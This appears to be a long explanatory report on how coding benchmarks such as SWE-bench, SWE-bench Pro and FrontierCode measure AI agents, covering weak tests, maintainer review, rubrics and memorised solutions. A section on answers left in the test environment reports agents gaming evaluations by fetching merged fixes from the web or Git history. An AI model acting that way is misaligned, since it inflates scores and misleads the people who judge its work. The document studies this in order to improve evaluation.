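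Audits are most useful when other researchers can apply the results. SWE-bench's public record of agents' patches let both the UTBoost team and Aggarwal and Hu recalculate old scores. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each SWE-bench Pro task, so nobody else can work out how a model did on the tasks OpenAI considered sound. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks of the solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

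### Scoring the tests

With enough correct and incorrect patches for the same task, researchers can measure both kinds of error directly. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, most of them from SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. They had coding agents write tests for each issue, then graded the tests by running them on every patch for that task.

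The acceptance rate (*a* in the formula above) is the share of correct patches that pass the agent's tests, and the rejection rate (*r*) is the share of incorrect patches that fail them. Both are averages over the tasks, so a task with many patches counts no more than one with few. The strictest measure, the joint validation rate, is the share of tasks in which the agent's tests fail on the original code, pass on the reference solution and correctly accept or reject every other patch.

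| Model | Fail on old code, pass on reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most incorrect patches, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. A test suite that always failed would reject every incorrect patch, so the rejection rate means little without the acceptance rate. Many of the correct patches were probably rejected by tests that failed even on the reference solution. The joint rates are low partly because wrongly accepting or rejecting any one of about 130 patches fails the task. The differences between the top three models could be due to chance.

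One task comes from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a user listed several network addresses in a setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution. But they didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that officially counts as incorrect. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that officially counts as correct.

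The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the agent's tests were too strict about the empty setting, and the official tests may have been too strict about the order. Lu and colleagues used the official tests to label the patches correct or incorrect, so any faults in those tests affect the scores. They tried to remove tasks with weak or overly specific official tests, but the Caddy task suggests that some remain.

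These results are only a partial warning about repairing benchmarks with model-written tests, because SWEPatchTest's agents had to work from the issue, while UTBoost and PROBE could use the reference solution to discard many bad tests. Still, a test can accept the reference solution and reject a different correct patch, so it would help to try new tests on varied correct patches before adding them.

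### How exposed the two formats are

Most of this evidence concerns patch tasks. Replace tasks avoid some of the unfair rejections, because the model is told the function's name, inputs and location. It can't fail by putting a fix in a different function or by not guessing a name like `get_annotation`. The tests are also less likely to cover several unrelated issues, because they are chosen to exercise one function.

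SWE-bench Pro shows that supplying names only partly solves the problem. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of its tasks, a higher share than in SWE-bench Verified, although the researchers had no known fair tasks from Pro to check for false alarms. Many of Scale AI's repairs added an exact value, piece of text or order that the tests already required. A docstring can leave out the same kinds of detail. If the Django date field were a replace task, a model would be told which function to write, but the docstring would still need to mention `"0-0-0"`.

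Replace tasks have no such advantage in avoiding tests that accept wrong code. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on HumanEval and a similar set of short functions, in which stronger tests lowered pass rates by 15% to 20%. Those benchmarks had few tests per problem, so the drop may be smaller on REPOCOD, which averages 314 per problem. But the number of tests matters less than what they check. For example, a test that calls `slugify` on "Hello World" runs the whole function body, but the version with the original bug would still pass.

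A replace task protects against incomplete changes like Trae's. If a benchmark builder removed the body of `escape()` after the developers' fix, `urlize()` would already include the matching change. The model could still write an `escape()` that produces the wrong codes, and the tests would have to catch that.

Tests for replace tasks are also easier to strengthen, because a harness can compare the new function with the original, as R2E-Eval1 does, on thousands of inputs. This is harder in a patch task, where two correct solutions may change different functions. But the extra inputs are useful only where the docstring specifies the output. For example, the original `slugify` returns an empty string for a title made entirely of spaces, so a comparison would reject a version that returned "untitled", even though the docstring doesn't rule it out.

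## Whether code that passes the tests could be merged

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that a patch works, and maintainers often send back working code. They may have to read, explain and change a merged patch for years, so they also care how it is written.

Suppose a model fixed the double hyphen like this:

```python
def slugify(text, sep="-"):
    """Return text in lower case with its words joined by sep."""
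    Result = text.strip().lower()
    while "  " in Result:
        Result = Result.replace("  ", " ")
    return sep.join(Result.split(" "))
```

The new body handles any number of spaces and passes both tests, but a maintainer would still have complaints. The loop repeats what `split()` already does, and `Result` breaks Python's convention of lowercase variable names. The patch adds no test, so a later change could reintroduce the bug unnoticed. It might also duplicate an existing function in the project. The maintainer would also object if the model had reformatted the rest of the file, as models prone to excessive editing might. Copying the title on every pass of the loop makes no noticeable difference on a blog, but similar copying could slow down a program that handles millions of records.

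A replace task avoids some of these problems because the docstring is already there and nobody expects new tests, but the new function body can still ignore the project's style or run slowly. METR, Cognition and the other groups that have studied whether passing code could be merged used patch tasks.

### Reviewing patches by hand

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, covers 18 issues from two large projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent with basic tools and hid the developers' tests from it. The agent's attempts passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

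METR's staff then picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of those attempts for five kinds of fault. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
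| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style-check or type problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Except for the one in the first row, the faults were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. Formatting problems were common even though the agent's prompt included an instruction to run the project's style checks.

One passing attempt added a function to stdlib-js that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several code points counts as one. The reviewers judged that it worked exactly like the developers' version. But the agent had written new code to count the characters, although the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary type checks. The reviewers also wanted more tests and better documentation. They estimated that this attempt needed another 15 minutes of work. Their estimates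 for the four passing attempts averaged 26 minutes, a third of the time the developers had spent on a whole issue.

Four passing attempts are very few. Even if half of all such patches were mergeable, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four was. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had more patches and better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and most of the patches had passed the tests. Five models wrote them, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which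 made the review more lenient.

METR also mixed in 47 of the developers' own patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, probably in part because reviewers disagree. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on. METR treated 68% as the best achievable result, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would score 34/68, or 50%.

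On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower in maintainer review than on the tests. The average gap was 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 developers' patches. The true acceptance rate for developers' code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. But METR found a similar result with a second measure that depends less on the final yes-or-no decision, the share of patches that maintainers rated as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the developers' patches met this standard, and the models' scores were again roughly half of their test scores.

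The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so part of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions comes from tests that accept wrong code. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, where GPT-5 did worse than Anthropic's models. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that person's standards.

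METR's study shows that a resolved rate of 60% was a poor guide to how many patches a project could have used without further work. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, while a developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better prompts might also have removed many of the faults.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

METR's method requires maintainers to read every new model's patches. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards once for each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects they maintain. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro.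 The model also receives the project's rules for testing and style, so it has more information about what reviewers will want than a model that sees only an issue.

Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that the maintainer has weighted by importance. Some criteria are blockers, faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. If a patch fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise, the score is

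*S* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

where *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose the `slugify` rubric had three blockers: the hidden tests pass, the patch includes a useful new test, and it changes only `blog/text.py` and its test file. The blockers have a total weight of 6, using `split()` instead of a loop has a weight of 3, and following the naming convention has a weight of 1. The patch with the loop would score zero because it has no new test. If it included a useful one, it would score 6/10.

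FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check behaviour, and the project's own commands to check that the project builds and meets its style rules. The harness checks the agent's new tests by running them on the old code, where they must fail, as fail-to-pass tests do. It also limits the files and lines a patch may change, to keep the patch within scope.

Language models do the rest of the grading. One judges the patch against the maintainer's written criteria for code quality. Another can adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording the agent chose. If the tests called a new function `clean_spaces` and the agent had named it `tidy_spaces`, the model would change the name in the tests. This avoids some unfair rejections, but a mistake by the grading model can change the score.

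Each published score is the average of five runs at the reasoning effort that gave the model its best result. Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (Diamond). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond. Opus 4.8's score on the full set is over 50%, as is common on benchmarks like SWE-bench. The newsletter Latent Space instead compared those SWE-bench scores with the model's 13% on Diamond, which covers only the hardest third of the tasks, and took the difference as a sign that coding is far from solved. Diamond scores then rose quickly, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

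### The second version

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version, released in October. It draws on 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, an update of the first release. The tasks also have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether the agent does what a careful reader of the request and the code would see is necessary. For example, if the blog had a separate function for tag addresses with the same `split(" ")` mistake, a thorough agent would fix both functions, even though the user complained only about posts.

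| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

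The new version separates the models much more clearly: the eight models' scores spanned 28 points on version 2.0, compared with about 11 on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the highest in its comparison.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark, because *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's own model, SWE-2, with its score on version 1.1. Cognition still published the new version, on which SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, fell just as far, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the company had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, so any gains from the extra training seem to have carried over.

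### Cost, disagreement and taste

Each FrontierCode task took its author more than 40 hours. The 150 tasks in the first version therefore took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Cognition replaced that version within five months. The company presents the hours as a reason to trust the benchmark. Reusing a rubric is much cheaper than paying maintainers to review every new model's patches, but few groups could afford to build a benchmark this way.

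A more basic objection is that maintainers disagree. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark's first release, calls the benchmark's approach closer to human code review than pass rates are, but says it makes the score subjective. Lu, Pan and colleagues accept that grading with rubrics is subjective and describe several safeguards. Each rubric's author must try to earn a good score with a lazy or wrong solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference. The rubric needs changing if the bad solution passes or the valid one fails. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric ranks them correctly, and Cognition's researchers review every task.

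Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors as evidence that this works, but it's unclear what the figure measures. They describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted than in SWE-bench Pro, and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds than in other leading benchmarks. The safeguards should make a rubric apply its author's standards consistently, but they can't show that another maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers. The 68% acceptance rate for developers' own patches in METR's study suggests that such disagreements are common.

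Some blockers can look like matters of taste. In one task, from the C++ project jsonschema, the model has to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch scores zero.

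Cognition replies that the shortcut works only while `LOG_WARNING()` and the error output write to the same place. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest to the screen. That is a good reason to ask for a change, but a weaker reason to give the patch no credit. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the author would fix the problem in a few minutes, whereas FrontierCode, like METR's maintainers, judges a first draft.

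Outsiders can't examine most of these choices, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't learn them in training. It lets other model makers use the evaluation, and Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, runs its own version. The firm's *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 tasks with three attempts at each. This provides a check on the scores, but not on whether the rubrics are fair. Ganhotra's proposed audit trail would help outsiders judge the rubrics, since a company could publish its review results without releasing the tasks.

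### Measuring quality with software

Researchers can measure quality with software instead of relying on reviewers' taste. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with the newer DeepSeek V3.2, using the same agent on SWE-bench Lite. The newer models each solved 133 tasks, compared with 108 for Sonnet 4 and 79 for R1.

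The researchers compared patches only on tasks that both models in a family had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek, so that a newer model would not appear to write worse code just because it solved harder tasks. They checked the patches with two programs that inspect code without running it. CodeQL looks for known patterns of security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene rates how easy the code's structure is to maintain.

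Neither program found a clear difference between older and newer models. With CodeQL, the two patches got the same result in 66 of the 71 Claude pairs and 52 of the 56 DeepSeek pairs. The remaining five Claude pairs and four DeepSeek pairs were too few for a statistically significant result, even if every difference had favoured the same model. The results therefore don't show that quality stayed the same. The newer models' patches used slightly more memory during the tests, about 2% more for Claude, with a smaller increase for DeepSeek.

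By CodeQL's count, half of the developers' own patches left the code with more problems than before, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. The projects had merged all of these developers' patches, so CodeQL's warnings aren't a good substitute for a maintainer's judgement. The study is therefore compatible with METR's finding that maintainers saw better code quality in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in Claude Opus 4. Patch size did change clearly, falling from a median of six changed lines with Claude Sonnet 4 to three with Claude Opus 4.6, but rising from DeepSeek R1 to V3.2.

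Running speed is easier to define than code quality. Peng and colleagues measured it by counting the instructions the processor executed, because that count varies less between runs than the time taken. They excluded tests that read files or use a network, because those delays would hide the effect of the patch. This left 339 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. For 262 of them, they had at least two different correct patches, counting the developers' own. Instruction counts differed significantly between patches on 42% of those 262 tasks.

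| Model | Tasks resolved | Running cost, with the developers' patch as 100% | Tasks on which its patch was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 101.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 97.5% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 97.9% | 26.3% |

The models' order in the last column is the reverse of their order in the first, but this is weak evidence that better models write slower code, because there are only four models and the two that wrote the fastest patch least often, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, are nearly tied. The average differences in speed are also small. They may understate the differences users would notice, because each measurement includes the test's own setup and checks, and most of these tests weren't designed to put the code under heavy load.

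Individual patches can differ in running time much more than the averages do. In one case Peng and colleagues examined, the slowest of three fixes for a bug took more than twice as long to run as the fastest. The two slower fixes brought back a large dependency (other code that the program had to load) that the developer had deliberately removed. All three fixes passed the tests, but a maintainer who knew why the dependency had been removed would probably have rejected those two.

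## Solutions that models have already seen

Whether a model has already seen a fix matters a great deal for a benchmark, because a model that has memorized the fix can pass a task without the skill that the task tests. A maintainer who receives a good patch has little reason to care whether its author had seen the fix before.

Both formats take most of their tasks from public projects, so the answers are usually online. If the blog were a popular open-source package, the original body of `slugify` would be in every release since the developers wrote it and in every copy of the repository. The fix for the double hyphen would be in every later version and on the pull request's page. More than 90% of SWE-bench's problems predate the training cut-off of most recent models (the date when their training data ends), according to *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*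 (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026).

This can help a model in three ways. It may have trained on the answer and be able to write the corrected `slugify` from memory. It may know the project but not the answer, and go straight to `blog/text.py` because it remembers that the text helpers are there. Or the answer may be somewhere in the test environment, where an agent can find it without remembering anything.

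A model's prior knowledge of a project makes its score a worse guide to how it would do on a company's private code. Using that knowledge isn't cheating, since a long-standing maintainer has it too, and someone who works on Django benefits from a model that knows Django.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time.

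Some issues mention a file, so the researchers also calculated scores for only the issues without file paths or import statements. The table gives the results for o3, the best model on Verified.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Correct file, all issues | Correct file, issues without paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69% | 63% |
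| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |
| RefactorBench (requests to reorganise code) | 39 | 43% | 42% |
| C# projects | 75 | 30% | 18% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text gives a maximum of 53% for the seven other projects, slightly below the charts.

All ten models did worse on the newer issues and on the other projects than on Verified. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects in general. The second conclusion is better supported. For example, one Django issue is titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". A programmer who knew Django could guess from the title that the file to change is `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, and so could a model that had read Django's code but had never seen this issue or its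 fix.

The differences between the sets could also have other causes. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. Newer issues may concern files that the developers added or moved after the model's training. The seven other projects include PyTorch and pandas, whose files may be harder to guess, and the paper doesn't compare their size with the SWE-bench projects'. RefactorBench's requests average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for the issues in Verified.

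Naming the correct file is only the first step in fixing a bug. A model that names `blog/text.py` still has to work out what is wrong with `split(" ")`.

Two other tests in the paper involve the code more directly. In one, the researchers deleted the functions that the developers' patch had changed, then gave the model the issue and the rest of the file and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the developers' corrected version. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

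Again, this result may reflect memory of the old function rather than the fix, because most of a corrected function is usually unchanged. A model that remembered the faulty `slugify` would score almost as high as one that remembered the repair. The result is more worrying for replace tasks, where the answer is the whole function body, but the researchers didn't run the code to see how much of it worked.

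In the remaining test, the model saw only the lines before each change and had to continue the file. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This is the paper's most direct evidence that models recall patches. But the paper did not compare these results with other benchmarks, and many fixes in Verified are only a line or two long, so some matches could be good guesses.

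*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites the paper as showing that models reproduce SWE-bench's reference patches far more often than similar code from elsewhere. That overstates the result, because the paper's comparisons with other code covered only file names and the text of whole functions.

### What models could recite

OpenAI found stronger evidence of recall in the February 2026 study that led it to drop SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, which were enough to supply the detail missing from the issue.

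OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the description, the reference solution and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details it hadn't already revealed. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked the strongest cases for excessive hints. OpenAI reports that, for some tasks, all three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem description.

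It published one example for each model, and they aren't equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username task. It produced the developers' patch with the right file, line numbers and code, which is hard to explain except by memory.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the developers' fix deleted those lines, so they had been in the project all along. The question also revealed what the fix was meant to stop. This is good evidence that the model remembered the file, but weaker evidence that it remembered the patch.
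- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. It wrote the developers' two new lines exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. It seems to have memorized the code but not exactly where it belonged. The developers put the check after the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that code, where it could reject valid logins.

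In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to solve the same three tasks from the issue text, five times each in separate sessions. For each of the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. All ten patches passed. For the Astropy task, it reasoned about the problem and wrote varied patches. Song therefore calls the earlier Astropy finding a false positive. That conclusion is too strong, because the earlier finding came from another model that was asked a different question.

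Identical patches aren't conclusive either. The username issue, as Gemini recited it, includes the corrected code, so a model could have copied it from there. But Claude's patches also fitted files it hadn't been shown, so it must have remembered some of the surrounding code.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recite, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for the models it tested. Human experts revealed each Verified issue a little at a time and checked whether the model supplied details it hadn't yet seen. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and every model gave details of the patch or tests for more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where the model named only a file or function, which it might have inferred from the issue. Some of the patch details may also have been inferred, especially for short fixes.

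The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticise the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better. That is possible, but OpenAI first became suspicious because of its own model.

### Warnings beside the scores

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had recited a complete patch word for word. Two months later, OpenAI put an asterisk next to GPT-5.5's score on the public tasks. According to Ganhotra, the note said that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a similar footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

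Accounts differ on what Anthropic did about those problems. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, says Anthropic left them out of its headline scores, but Ganhotra complains that the laboratories keep reporting scores they know to be affected. Neither quoted warning indicates how much of a score might come from memory.

Some benchmark builders look for memorisation by comparing successful patches with the developers' own. Researchers did this for 204 passing patches on *DDBench* (2026), a set of debugging tasks from distributed systems. They found that 44 shared no line with the developers' changes and 53 closely resembled them. Success didn't depend on the bug's age or the project's popularity. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation but say they can't rule it out. A model could have memorised the cause of a bug and still fix it with different code,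 and a short fix can match the developers' without memorisation because there is only one obvious way to write it.

### Answers left in the test environment

The Git history in SWE-bench's containers originally included commits made after each task's starting point. An agent could list those commits, find the fix and copy it. The SWE-bench team had tried to hide the later history but found that its method didn't work. It said that only recent models had begun to use the loophole, and only on a small fraction of tasks. It then removed the later commits from the containers and did further cleanup in early 2026.

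In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the problem for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, by using a model to audit the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it had searched the Git history for the fix, in containers that predated SWE-bench's repair. Overall, the auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the answer.

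Cursor then closed both routes. Its harness deletes the Git history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The table shows results on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Usual harness | History and internet closed |
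|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor's Composer 2.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with the usual harness and lower when the models can't access the answers. Cursor is testing its competitors and promotes its own private benchmark in the same article, but the result hardly favors its own model.

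On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in successful runs on about 55% of all tasks, but blocking access to the fixes lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. The true share may be higher, because blocking the internet also cuts off documentation that an agent could legitimately use.

An installed program can also reveal that a fix exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool, using the copy of jq in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

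If the builder of a replace task installed the blog as a package before removing the body of `slugify`, the original function might still be in Python's library folder. It would also be in the earlier Git history. Superconductor, which also found agents looking for the original pull requests, removes later commits but keeps the earlier ones. This suits patch tasks, because programmers often read a project's history to understand a bug, but in a replace task it would leave the answer in the repository.

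### Newer tasks

Benchmarks can avoid testing models on solutions they have already seen by using issues that developers resolved after the models' training data ends. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding such tasks, but the supply is small. SWE-rebench's March 2026 set has 110 tasks, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about nine points. Builders also have to keep replacing the tasks, which makes it hard to compare newer models with older ones.

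Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand warn that restricting a benchmark to new projects can also make it too easy, because young projects tend to be simpler. Using new issues from established projects avoids this, but the models will still have seen those projects in training. CodeWalk's combinations of old bugs are new, but the fix for each bug is still public.

Early evidence suggested that an issue's difficulty didn't depend on when it was resolved. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites a statement to this effect in the original SWE-bench paper. But the best model in the SWE-bench paper solved under 5% of the tasks in the standard tests, so it had few successes that memorization could explain.

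### Restricted licences and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to limit contamination through the choice of projects. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Only Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from startups | Only Scale AI, which publishes scores |

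The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, but the later warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the licences didn't fully prevent it.

The choice of tasks in the held-out set is secret, but the code and its fixes are still public. The set is mainly useful for comparison. If a model did much better on the public set than on this similar one, its developers might have tuned it to the public tasks. The 2025 paper gives no scores for the held-out set.

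Private code offers the best protection against both memorised answers and familiarity with the project. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Memory may account for some of the gap, but the commercial projects may also be harder, and comparing the two sets can't separate these effects.

No outsider could check the held-out or commercial tasks as OpenAI checked the public ones in July. FrontierCode's private tasks have the same drawback.

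OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for benchmarks. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, experts write tasks for codebases they know. An original task has no old pull request that a model could recall or look up. But writing one takes a lot of skilled work (40 hours per task for FrontierCode), and if the builders publish the solutions, later models may train on them.

### Altering familiar code

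Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the SWE-bench Verified tasks but disguised the projects. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames files and functions throughout the project, changes the order of functions within files, and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The system leaves the names of outside libraries unchanged. The harness translates the agent's commands and edits back, so the original tests can still check the result.

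| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% with all four changes. Agents also needed more steps, mostly to navigate the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

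The disguise could simply make the code harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on the 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, and it solved 17.27%, or 19 tasks, both with and without the changes. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps is more informative. It rose by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks, which suggests that much of the extra work on Verified came from losing familiar names.

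Other alterations deliberately make code harder. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand's GeneBench adds features such as extra modules and calls to outside libraries while keeping a program's behaviour the same. Thirteen models did 35.2% worse on average on the altered programs, but the drop doesn't measure how much they had relied on memory, because the programs had also become more complex.

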